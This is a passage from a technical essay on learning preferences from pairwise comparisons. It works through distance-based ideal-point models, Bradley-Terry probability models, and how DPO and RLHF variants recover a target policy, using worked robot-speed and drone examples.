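For runs of several steps, the same target can rank two runs in opposite orders, depending on how we combine the gaps at each step. Suppose the target is a steady speed of 1. A run at speeds 2, 2, 2 is off by one unit three times, and a run at 1, 1, 3 is off by two units once. Adding up the gaps gives 3 and 2, so the second run is closer. Ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, gives 1.73 and 2, so the first is closer. The first is also closer by a third measure that Elkind and colleagues mention, the largest single gap, which suits someone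 who cares only about the worst disagreement.

### Why the midpoint never comes last

The problem with the middle speed does not go away if the target is random. Take two behaviours, *x* and *y*, written as lists of numbers. Their midpoint is the average of the two lists, so the midpoint of 1, 1, 1 and 3, 3, 3 is 2, 2, 2. If *z* is a run that the target policy produces, then

$$\left\lVert \frac{x+y}{2}-z\right\rVert=\left\lVert \frac{x-z}{2}+\frac{y-z}{2}\right\rVert\le \frac{1}{2}\lVert x-z\rVert+\frac{1}{2}\lVert y-z\rVert$$

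The inequality holds because a straight path is never longer than a detour. It holds for every run that the target might produce, so it also holds on average over those runs:

$$d\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)\le\frac{d(x)+d(y)}{2}$$

The midpoint's distance from the target is at most the average of the two ends' distances. A distance function with this property is *convex*. An average cannot exceed the larger of two numbers, so the midpoint is at least as close to the target as the farther end. Adding up distances over steps, or adding state distances to action distances, preserves the inequality, so the result covers the measure that Wilson and colleagues used. If the model allows for random error in the judge's choices, it must still give the midpoint at least an even chance against one of the ends. If a judge picks each end over the midpoint much more than half the time, no target, deterministic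 or random, explains her answers.

This test requires that the robot can carry out the midpoint. The parcel robot can, because its position is the sum of its speeds. For a bicycle, averaging two possible rides step by step may give a ride that no bicycle could make. The judge would then never see the midpoint, so the restriction would not affect her answers.

A random target can match lopsided preferences, such as those of the judge who wants speed 2 but dislikes speed 3 more than speed 1. If the target drives at speed 2 with probability 0.8 and at speed 1 with probability 0.2, the expected distances are 0.8 for speed 1, 0.2 for speed 2 and 1.2 for speed 3, which matches her ranking. Random targets can produce every single-peaked ranking of single-step speeds, because the expected distance can follow any convex curve whose slope stays between −1 and 1. However, a robot that copies this target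 drives at speed 1 a fifth of the time, although the judge always wanted speed 2.

### Three openings in a wall

With more than one dimension, random targets cause a stranger problem. Suppose a drone has to fly through one of three openings in a wall, and the centres of the openings form a triangle with sides of 1 metre. The target policy uses each opening a third of the time. A drone that flies through one opening is at a distance of 0 from the target in a third of cases and 1 in the others. A drone that flies at the centre of the triangle is always 1/√3 metres away. The expected distances are

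$$d(\text{opening})=\frac{0+1+1}{3}\approx0.667\qquad d(\text{centre})=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx0.577$$

The model therefore predicts that the judge prefers the run that hits the wall, which the target policy never does. With σ = 1 in the probit rule, she would pick it over a given opening about 54 per cent of the time. Squaring the distances makes the prediction worse, since the expected values become 0.667 for an opening and 0.333 for the wall. With only two openings and unsquared distances, the model predicts a tie, because either opening and the point halfway between them have the same expected distance, 0.5.

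A learner that somehow found this target would copy it and fly safely through an opening. But a real judge rejects the run that hits the wall, and each of those answers counts as evidence against the policy she wants. The problem is more direct if a designer trains a policy only to stay close to good recordings. If equal numbers of recordings go through each opening, a policy that aims at the wall has the lowest average distance. The method of An and colleagues also pushes the policy away from rejected segments, which can prevent this if some of those segments show crashes.

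### Ideal points

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a similar distance model, in which a person and the options she ranks all have positions on one line. The person's position is her *ideal point*, the best option she can imagine, which need not exist. If her ideal point is a speed of 1.8 and we fold the line there, speed 2 lies 0.2 from the fold, speed 1 lies 0.8 from it and speed 3 lies 1.2 from it, so she ranks them in that order. Researchers see only the rankings and have to recover the line from them, a method Coombs called *unfolding*.

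One person's ranking can always be written as closeness to a target, as the line construction showed. Several people's rankings of the same options are harder to fit, because each option must have the same position for everyone. If three people each rank a different speed last, their rankings cannot all fit on one line, because only the options at the two ends can be farthest from a target. They can fit on a plane, with the speeds at the corners of a triangle.

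Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2007) worked out in *Euclidean preferences* how many dimensions such a map needs. For *n* people and *m* options, it never needs more than the smaller of *n* and *m* − 1, and some sets of rankings need at least the smaller of *n* − 1 and *m* − 1. To show that *n* dimensions are enough, they gave each person an axis, put the options along it in her order of preference, and placed her ideal point on it far beyond her favourite. At that distance, differences along her own axis outweigh those along all the others.

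The result also applies to a single judge whose target varies with the situation. She may rank the speeds differently in a clear corridor, a crowded one and a wet one, and each ranking is then treated as if it came from a different person. With three speeds, two dimensions are enough for any number of situations. If the speeds are at the corners of a triangle, the judge can have any ranking in any situation, including one that puts speed 2 last.

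But with this freedom, the model learns less from each answer. On a line, a judge who prefers speed 1 to speed 2 must also prefer speed 2 to speed 3, so one answer settles a second question that would have to be asked separately on the triangle. The restriction that makes the distance model wrong about some judges also lets it learn the others' preferences from fewer answers.

*Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) restates a formula that Bennett and Hays derived for the largest number of strict rankings that ideal points can produce when the options' positions are fixed. For ten behaviours, the formula gives the following results.

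| Features that describe each behaviour | Rankings that some ideal point can produce | Share of all 3,628,800 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 916 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 10,366 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 342,964 | 9.5% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

A run of ten steps with several numbers per step has at least nine features. A fixed measure of closeness may then allow every ranking of ten unrelated runs, provided the target can lie anywhere. In practice, the target must be something that a policy in the chosen family would do, and much of the restriction on rankings comes from this limit. Runs that lie between other runs are more informative, since the midpoint argument holds for any number of features.

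Checking whether a large set of rankings fits a map is easy only when the map is a line. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (2022) reports Peters's proof that the problem is NP-hard in two or more dimensions, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

### When more is always better

Some preferences have no best amount. For example, a judge may always want a delivery robot to go faster. The distance model can represent this preference only if the target is at or beyond the limit of what is possible. If the robot's top speed is 3, a target of 3 gives the right answers. If the hospital then fits a motor that reaches speed 4, the same target wrongly predicts that she prefers speed 3 to speed 4.

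A target far beyond the limit avoids this mistake. If the target lies at a distance *M* in the direction *u*, where *u* has length 1, then as *M* grows

$$\lVert y-Mu\rVert-\lVert x-Mu\rVert\;\longrightarrow\;u\cdot(x-y)$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two sums of features, both weighted by *u*. A reward function that is a weighted sum of features is therefore the limit of a distance model as its target moves to infinity. No policy can reach such a target, so the robot has nothing to copy and has to plan, as it would with any other reward.

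Programmers sometimes switch between the two models without changing the name. Chen (2024), in *PAL*, models each user of a language model by an ideal point in a learned space of responses. The version of this method in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) still uses the term "ideal point", but it scores a response by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the ideal point and adding the results. If the ideal point is (1, 0), a response exactly at that point scores 1, which is lower than the score of 3 for a response at (3, 0).

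A learner can also make the opposite mistake and find a best amount that nobody has in mind. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, studied decisions on applicants to an engineering doctoral programme. They took 33 applicants who won fellowships, 33 who were admitted without one and 34 who were rejected, and assumed that the committee preferred anyone in a higher group to anyone in a lower one, which gave 3,333 comparisons. They expected the ideal applicant to have the maximum on every score, but the fitted ideal did not.

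| Score | Fitted ideal | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 4.06 | 4.0 |
| Entrance test, quantitative | 162.5 | 170 |
| Entrance test, verbal | 158.1 | 170 |
| Entrance test, writing | 4.68 | 6 |
| Recommendation letters | 15.3 | 20.1 |

Only the grade average had a fitted target at the edge of its range. Xu and Davenport attribute the other results to information missing from their data. Committees look at much more than these scores, and many rejected applicants had better test results than some fellowship winners, so a lower score could look like an advantage. Taken literally, the fitted model would rate an otherwise ideal applicant lower for a perfect quantitative score. A robot's learner could likewise settle on a moderate speed if fast runs tended to be bad for a reason that its features did not record.

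One remedy is to combine a target with a separate bonus. The economist Yaron Azrieli analyses elections in which a voter with ideal policy *y* ranks candidate *i* by

$$v_i-\lVert x_i-y\rVert^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the candidate's position and *v*ᵢ is a *valence* score, a bonus for qualities that every voter likes, such as honesty. Someone judging a robot's rides could likewise have a target speed and also want every ride to be as smooth as possible. The bonus has to come from something measurable, because if each behaviour could have any bonus, the bonuses alone could reproduce any ranking and the target would again explain nothing.

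### Learning the measure along with the target

A learner that doesn't know the right measure can try to infer it from the same answers. Most work of this kind uses a *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives features different weights and lets them interact. For a single ideal point *u*, the squared distance is

$$\lVert x-u\rVert_M^2=(x-u)^{\top}M(x-u)$$

*M* is a table of weights with one row and one column for each feature. Suppose the features are the robot's speed and its clearance from people, and *M* has 1 in each diagonal entry and −0.8 in the other two. A run with one unit more speed and one unit more clearance than the target has a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so its distance is 0.63. A run with one unit more speed and one unit less clearance has a distance of 1.90. The ordinary distance would be 1.41 for both runs.

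Finding *M* and *u* together looks hard because they multiply each other. But when Xu and Davenport subtract the squared distances of two items, the term that contains *u* twice cancels:

$$\lVert x_i-u\rVert_M^2-\lVert x_j-u\rVert_M^2=x_i^{\top}Mx_i-x_j^{\top}Mx_j-2(x_i-x_j)^{\top}Mu$$

If we treat *Mu* as a single unknown list of numbers, the expression becomes linear in the unknowns, and standard methods can solve for them. In simulations with two features and 100 items, this approach recovered the ideal point and the ranking better than two methods that assumed ordinary distance. When ordinary distance was correct, it did almost as well as they did. Xu and Davenport also tested it on 88 applicants whom the department had scored from 1 to 10. With fewer than a fifth of the available comparisons, it picked out over 90 per cent of the top 22. A simple weighted sum of the scores might have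 done so too, so this is not strong evidence that the department had an ideal applicant in mind.

Learning the measure requires many more answers. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) count the unknowns. With 10 features, *M* has 55 separate entries and the ideal point has 10, so the learner needs at least 65 comparisons even if each one reveals the exact difference between two squared distances. Real answers reveal only which distance is smaller. If people have different ideal points but the same *M*, the learner can pool their answers, and with 55 people the minimum falls to 11 comparisons each.

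To recover both the measure and each person's ideal point, the learner needs every person to answer at least as many questions as there are features, however many people take part. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) studies what the learner can find out about the measure when people answer fewer questions.

None of this helps model the judge who dislikes speed 2. Canal and colleagues allow only tables *M* that never produce a negative squared distance, and every such measure obeys the midpoint inequality. Learning *M* can correct the weight of a feature or the way two features combine, but it can't make a middle speed rank below both a slower and a faster one. Allowing negative squared distances would make this possible, but the target would then be the worst behaviour instead of the best.

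### Choosing better features

Better features can make her preferences fit a single target. If we describe each speed by its gap from walking pace, speeds 1 and 3 both become 1 and speed 2 becomes 0, so a target of 1 fits exactly. For the drone, a useful feature would be its clearance from the wall. In both cases the designer has to know why the judge dislikes the middle option, and a designer who knew that might have written a reward function instead.

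A neural network can learn the features instead. Chen's method takes a language model's internal representation of each response and trains a small network to map it into the space where the ideal points lie. Its accuracy was competitive with strong reward models on human preferences over text summaries and generated images. For robot control, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) scores a trajectory by how well it matches preferred trajectories in a learned representation. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) develops a theory of learning non-linear measures. But a flexible enough network can place behaviours almost anywhere, which gives it the same freedom as the line construction. Good predictions from such a model therefore show that the form is convenient but do not show that people have ideal points.

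Learning the measure from separate questions about similarity avoids this circularity. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) fits a Mahalanobis distance to answers to questions such as "is *x* closer to *y* or to *z*?" *Metric Learning in an RKHS* points out that, under the distance model, a preference is an answer to the same kind of question with *x* hidden. Experimenters could first ask people which of two robot runs looks more like a third, and fit the measure to those answers alone. They could then test whether one target, combined with that measure, predicts which runs the same people prefer. A poor fit would be hard to interpret, since two runs can look almost identical even if one clips a patient's foot.

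We can also replace geometric distance with a measure that is 0 if an action matches the target's action and 1 if it differs. The expected distance at each step is then 1 minus the probability that the target takes that action. If the target drives at speed 1 or speed 3 with equal probability, the expected distance is 0.5 for speeds 1 and 3, and 1 for speed 2, as the judge wants. For the drone, it is 0.667 for each opening and 1 for the wall. The midpoint argument no longer applies, because this measure ignores how far apart two different actions are.

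## Can closeness be measured by how probable the target makes a behaviour?

Like the measure that only checks whether two actions match, the probability model ignores how far apart two behaviours are. It uses the probability that the target policy gives to each behaviour as the positive score in the Bradley–Terry rule:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(A)+p^*(B)}$$

Here p*(A) is the probability of behaviour A under the target. With this measure, a single target can have two peaks. Suppose the target drives at speed 1 with probability 0.45, speed 2 with probability 0.10 and speed 3 with probability 0.45. The judge then prefers speed 1 to speed 2 about 82% of the time, prefers speed 3 to speed 2 just as often, and picks speeds 1 and 3 equally often when comparing those two.

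### What a learned reward contains

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, asked what ordinary reward learning finds if people judge in this way. They call p* the judge's *implicit preference distribution*. Suppose she follows the formula above, and every pair of behaviours has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Their theorem states that the best-fitting reward is then

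$$r(x)=\log p^*(x)+\text{constant}$$

for every behaviour *x*. The proof takes three steps:

1. The learner adjusts the reward to make the judge's answers as probable as possible. With unlimited answers, the best it can do is to match the rate at which she prefers A to B, for every pair.
2. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this rate depends only on the difference between two scores. A perfect match therefore requires r(A) − r(B) to equal log p*(A) − log p*(B).
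3. It follows that r(A) − log p*(A) equals r(B) − log p*(B). Since this holds for every pair, the gap between the reward and the log-probability is the same for all behaviours.

For the three speeds, a learner might find rewards of 1.5, 0 and 1.5. Raising *e* to each reward gives 4.48, 1 and 4.48, and dividing these by their sum gives the target's probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45.

Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated the theorem with behaviours that were single numbers between −10 and 10. The judge was a program whose distribution had 40 per cent of its probability in a narrow peak at −2.5 and the rest in a broader peak at 2.5. It compared 32,768 random pairs. A small neural network trained on these answers closely recovered both peaks and the trough between them.

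The theorem applies if people judge by probability, and Dumoulin and colleagues call the choice of rule an empirical question. For any finite list of behaviours, comparisons cannot test whether p* exists separately from whether the Bradley–Terry rule holds, because exponentiating and rescaling any set of rewards gives a probability distribution. The probability model adds the interpretation that the scores show how often a good policy would produce each behaviour.

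If that interpretation is right, the learner can use the logarithm of its own policy's probabilities in place of a separate reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's probabilities and the target's probabilities must each add up to 1, so the constant has to be zero and the best fit is the target itself.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers who train language models on preferences rarely want to forget the model they started with. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward to comparisons and then look for the policy π with the highest value of

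$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *y* is a response and π_ref is the starting model. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). To derive it, we first combine the two terms of the objective:

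$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_r(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π_r add up to 1. It does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π_r. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by e^{r/β} and rescales the results. Solving for the reward gives

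$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}\quad\text{where}\quad s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) adjusts π until this formula makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains implicitly, through π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO performed as well as or better than existing methods, with almost no tuning.

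The penalised objective has an implicit target. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as moving a model towards a target distribution, π_r. They treat the choice of target and the method of approaching it as separate decisions.

Because DPO uses only ratios of probabilities, it can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, much as the policy of An and colleagues could drift away from both segments. Suppose two responses each start with a probability of 0.2. If the preferred one falls to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.02, their ratio rises from 1 to 5, so the fit improves. But the combined probability of the other responses, which nobody compared, rises from 0.6 to 0.88.

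### The same answers, two different targets

Suppose the robot's starting policy drives at speed 2 with probability 0.6 and at speeds 1 and 3 with probability 0.2 each. As above, the judge prefers each of speeds 1 and 3 to speed 2 by odds of 4.5 to 1. With β = 1, DPO fits her answers perfectly with a policy that chooses speeds 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Whether this policy is her target depends on how she arrived at her answers.

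Dumoulin and colleagues work out two cases. In one, she judges each behaviour by how much more probable her target makes it than the starting policy does. The DPO formula then describes her correctly, and the trained policy is her target. In the other, she uses her target's probabilities directly, and DPO converges to

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the starting policy multiplied by a version of the target, which is flatter than the target itself when β is above 1.

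| Speed | Starting policy | Policy after DPO | Target if she allows for the starting policy | Target if she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, since both targets predict the same answers. The difference can be large. If she ignores the starting policy and the designer sets β to 4, the trained robot drives at speed 2 half the time, although that is the speed she likes least. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula with their two-peaked judge. They started from a broad bell curve and trained with β at 1, 4 and 16. The results matched the predicted product each time.

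A person who sees two responses does not know how probable the starting model makes them, so she cannot literally divide by those probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that she might still disregard the model's existing fluency and judge only the improvement. An experimenter could test this by asking people to compare the same two responses after reading samples from different starting models. If people allow for the starting model, their answers should depend on which model's samples they read.

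### Why long answers lose

Unlike the robot's runs, texts vary in length. A language model produces a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. Suppose one text has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has 40 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each. Each token in the long text is twice as probable, but the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the short one. The probability model therefore predicts that the judge will practically never choose the long text.

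Dumoulin and colleagues measured this effect with three language models trained on sentences from a standard collection. They trained one model only on sentences of up to 20 tokens, one only on sentences of 30 to 50, and one on all sentences under 50. Each model then served as the target of a programmed judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30.

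| Sentences the judge's model learned from | Ordinary rule | Length-normalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 100% | 100% |
| All lengths | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| Long only | 97.3% | 5.3% |

The judge in the bottom row has a target that almost never produces a short sentence, yet under the ordinary rule it chooses the short sentence 97 per cent of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since people have no reason to favour short texts just because fewer of them are possible. They add that people tend to slightly favour longer responses in real feedback.

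Their correction gives each text *x* of |x| tokens the score

$$p^*(x)^{1/|x|}$$

This is the geometric average of the token probabilities. In the example, the short text now scores 0.1 and the long one 0.2, so the judge prefers the long text 67 per cent of the time. A second theorem shows that the learner can still recover p* if both it and the judge use this rule. Dumoulin and colleagues tested this on a single programmed judge that liked short and long sentences but not those in between. After training on 32,768 comparisons, the model produced mostly short and long sentences. When the comparisons instead pooled answers from two judges, one that liked short sentences and one that liked long ones, the model produced many medium-length sentences.

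The correction can also favour long texts too much. If we add 10 filler tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, to the 10-token text, its score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the judge prefers the padded version 75 per cent of the time. DPO instead reduces the original bias by dividing by the starting model's probabilities, which are also low for long texts.

Length is one case of a wider problem. A target may spread its probability over many equally good versions of a behaviour. Suppose a target gives polite answers 90 per cent of the time, divided equally among 100 wordings, and a single rude answer 10 per cent of the time. Each polite wording has a probability of 0.009 and the rude answer has 0.1, so the model predicts that the judge prefers the rude answer to any given polite one 92 per cent of the time. Normalising by length does not help if all the answers are equally long. A designer could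 group equivalent wordings and compare the totals, but would first have to decide which wordings are equivalent, just as someone using the distance model has to choose a measure.

### Assuming a target language model

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), which first appeared under the title *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, makes the target policy its starting point. It assumes that an ideal language model π* exists and that people follow the Bradley–Terry rule, where the positive score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

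$$s(y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The positive number γ controls how strongly differences in probability affect the judge's preferences. If π* makes one response eight times as probable as another, the judge prefers it 89 per cent of the time with γ = 1 and 74 per cent with γ = 0.5. Designers choose γ in advance, usually between 0 and 1.

A learner that fits this formula to *n* comparisons approaches π* under three conditions. The first, *realisability*, requires the target to be among the policies that the learner can represent. *Boundedness* limits how far the log-probability of any response may lie from the average. *Coverage* requires that a policy which is accurate on the responses people compared cannot be badly wrong on the responses that π* would give. A number C measures how far the error can grow between the two. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

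$$\text{average over prompts of }\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\;\le\;K\cdot\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here π̂ is the learned policy, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and K depends on the limits set by boundedness. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the bound. An earlier proof method would give a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it would take four times as many comparisons.

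The rate is good, but the constant K/γ² can be enormous. Under the explicit formula in the proof, it is about 160,000 when γ = 0.5 and no candidate policy makes its most probable response more than about 7 times as probable as its least probable one. If that ratio can reach 55, the constant is about 3.9 billion. The responses of a real language model differ in probability by far larger factors, as the two texts of 10 and 40 tokens did. *Beyond RLHF* lists this exponential growth as a problem for future work. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but a developer cannot use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect.

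It is also hard to cover the possible behaviours with comparisons. In the sentence experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sentences of up to 50 tokens allowed more than 10²²³ sequences, while the judge answered 32,768 questions. They leave open why so few comparisons steer a language model at all. The starting model may already concentrate on sensible text, or training may improve the model without bringing it close to the full distribution.

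### The case against a fixed penalty

If people judge by the formula in *Beyond RLHF*, the usual RLHF objective generally does not lead to π*, even with unlimited comparisons. For the robot with γ = 1, a fixed penalty of β = 1 gives the policy 0.375, 0.25, 0.375, while the target is 0.45, 0.10, 0.45. More comparisons make the reward more accurate, but the penalty still pulls the robot towards its starting policy. If the designer reduces β towards zero as comparisons accumulate, the robot stops using speed 2 altogether, although the target uses it a tenth of the time. When a single response has the highest reward, a language model trained in this way ends up always giving that response.

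The paper's remedy adds a bonus for randomness. The policy now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

H is the *entropy*, which is highest when all responses are equally probable. If β falls to zero, the best policy is proportional to e^{r/γ}, which is π*. Rewarding entropy has the same effect as penalising divergence from a uniform policy, which gives every response the same probability. So this method also keeps a fixed penalty, but the penalty pulls the policy towards uniform instead of towards the starting model.

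In a small test with 10 prompts and 10 possible responses, *Beyond RLHF* tried both objectives on 32 to 65,536 simulated comparisons, tuning β separately each time. The error of ordinary RLHF levelled off above zero, while that of the corrected version kept falling. The simulated judge followed the assumed formula. With a judge who allows for the starting model, the result would have been reversed, because the fixed penalty would then lead to the target and the correction would lead away from it.

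The paper also derives counterparts to DPO and to REBEL, a method that trains a policy to reproduce the differences between learned rewards. The DPO counterpart omits the division by π_ref and adds an explicit KL penalty. In the main experiment, language models with 6.9 billion parameters wrote summaries, and GPT-4 compared these with summaries written by people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

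| How the policy learns | Established method | Counterpart derived from a target |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from comparisons | 55.6 (DPO) | 59.0 |
| By reproducing a learned reward's judgements | 82.5 (REBEL) | 83.9 |
| By reinforcement learning on a learned reward | 82.0 (RLHF) | 84.0 |

The counterparts do slightly better, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point over three training runs. Training with a learned reward makes a much bigger difference, about 25 points. *Beyond RLHF* explains this with its bounds. A method that uses comparisons only to fit a reward needs them to cover the simpler set of reward models, while DPO needs them to cover the whole set of policies. The explanation is plausible, but the bounds are only upper limits on the error, so the actual errors could be in a different order.

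On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter model, the counterpart to DPO won 53.2 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark, where DPO won 44.7 per cent, and the two were almost level on another. This gain may not come from the target assumption, because the counterpart also computes its KL penalty on fresh responses from the model in training, which DPO does not. In the summary experiment, this kept the trained model less than half as far from the starting model as DPO did. The theorems, however, set this penalty to zero. Nobody knows π* for summaries or chat, so a win rate cannot show whether a method has approached it.

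### Is the assumption too strong?

*Beyond RLHF* answers this objection by arguing that the Bradley–Terry rule is conventional and that the framework could be extended to other rules. It also argues that linking people's scores to a target language model makes a guarantee possible, and makes explicit an assumption that existing methods already rely on.

Most researchers use this rule, but people may not follow it. The link to a target is also a weak description of people's answers, because any scores that fit the comparisons correspond to some π*, whatever the value of γ. With γ = 1, odds of 4.5 to 1 mean that the target uses speed 2 for 10 per cent of steps. With γ = 0.5, the same odds mean 2.4 per cent. No comparison can provide evidence for one value over the other, so the designer's choice of γ partly determines which target is attributed to the judge.

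The link makes a strong assumption about what the robot should do, because it turns the consistency of a judge's answers into the frequency of an action. Suppose a judge always wants speed 2, but the video is blurred and she picks it over speed 3 only 80 per cent of the time. With γ = 1, the learner concludes that a good robot would drive at speed 3 a quarter as often as at speed 2. With a sharper video she would make fewer mistakes, so the target would change even though her wishes had not. The argument against the fixed penalty has the same weakness, because someone who ranks speed 2 last may be happy with a robot that never uses it.

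Frequencies matter for some purposes. Go and colleagues discuss preferences about a whole set of outputs, such as wanting half of the people in generated texts to be women. A target distribution can express this preference, but a score for a single text cannot. Pairwise answers are still a poor way to detect it. A judge who chooses a biography of a woman over a biography of a man half the time may want an equal mix, or may not care about gender. Asking her to compare two sets of ten biographies would show which is true.

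The formula also uses the probability of the whole response, so it too is biased against long texts. A γ below 1 reduces this bias but cannot reverse it. The claim that existing methods already contain the assumption is also only partly right. DPO's formula divides by the starting model's probability, and the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with a reward. Both can be rewritten as statements about a target, but the target differs, as the robot's two columns of probabilities showed.

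### When the learner cannot represent the target

Realisability rarely holds exactly for a language model, because the model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses and so cannot produce every distribution over them. The derivation of DPO assumes that it can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when this assumption fails, DPO finds the closest reward that the policy can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

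Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. A single number θ controls the policy:

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\right)$$

At the start, θ is 0 and the responses are equally probable. Response 2 is the best, but the policy can make it more probable only by making response 1 less probable. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. People usually prefer response 1, and DPO can match this preference only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of response 2. The outcome with β = 10 is as follows.

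| Most frequent comparison | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the starting policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.97 |
| 1 against 2 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.02 |

When people mostly compare responses 1 and 3, training makes the policy worse and reverses the order of the best two responses. This happens even though the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, and it would happen even with unlimited answers and perfect optimisation. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ here whichever pair was compared more often. But this also assumes realisability, since the reward model must be able to represent the true reward.

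Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable score. These scores absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty stops them from absorbing anything that would change the best policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general feedback and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. It answered 39.3 per cent correctly after AuxDPO, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 25.4 per cent before either. When the training data came from the same exam, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 52.0 to 46.6 per cent. The method's theory covers only small departures from the starting model, and exam questions have a correct answer, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model has matched a person's target.

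The result also depends on how the learner measures its remaining error. Go and colleagues point out that all the standard divergences lead to the target if the policy can represent it, but can lead to different policies if it cannot. For example, the target might be the distribution with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5, while the policy can only produce a single bell curve. Minimising KL(p*‖π) heavily penalises the policy for missing anything the target does, so the best curve stretches over both peaks and is centred at 0.5, where the target's density is about a twentieth of its maximum. Minimising KL(π‖p*) penalises the policy for doing things the target avoids, which favours a curve over one of the peaks. For the drone with several openings in the wall, the first measure can send it into the wall and the second towards one opening. In tests on 13 language tasks, Go and colleagues found that no divergence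 was always best, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between these two, often did well.

Newer guarantees still rely on realisability. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the comparisons, but its proof assumes that the set of policies is expressive enough. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) drops the Bradley–Terry rule and defines the target as the distribution of responses people prefer. Its error bound includes a term for the best fit available to the model, which disappears only if the model can represent the target.

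Dropping the rule still leaves the target ambiguous. Suppose the preferred responses are the winners of comparisons between random speeds, each equally likely to appear, and the judge answers as she did at the beginning. Speeds 1 and 3 then each make up 40 per cent of the winners, and speed 2 makes up 19 per cent. These shares are yet another target from the same judge, and they depend on what she was shown. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the starting model, no behaviour can be more than twice as common among the winners as it was in that model, however strongly she prefers it.

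## Do people judge by difference from the best behaviour, or by what the difference costs?

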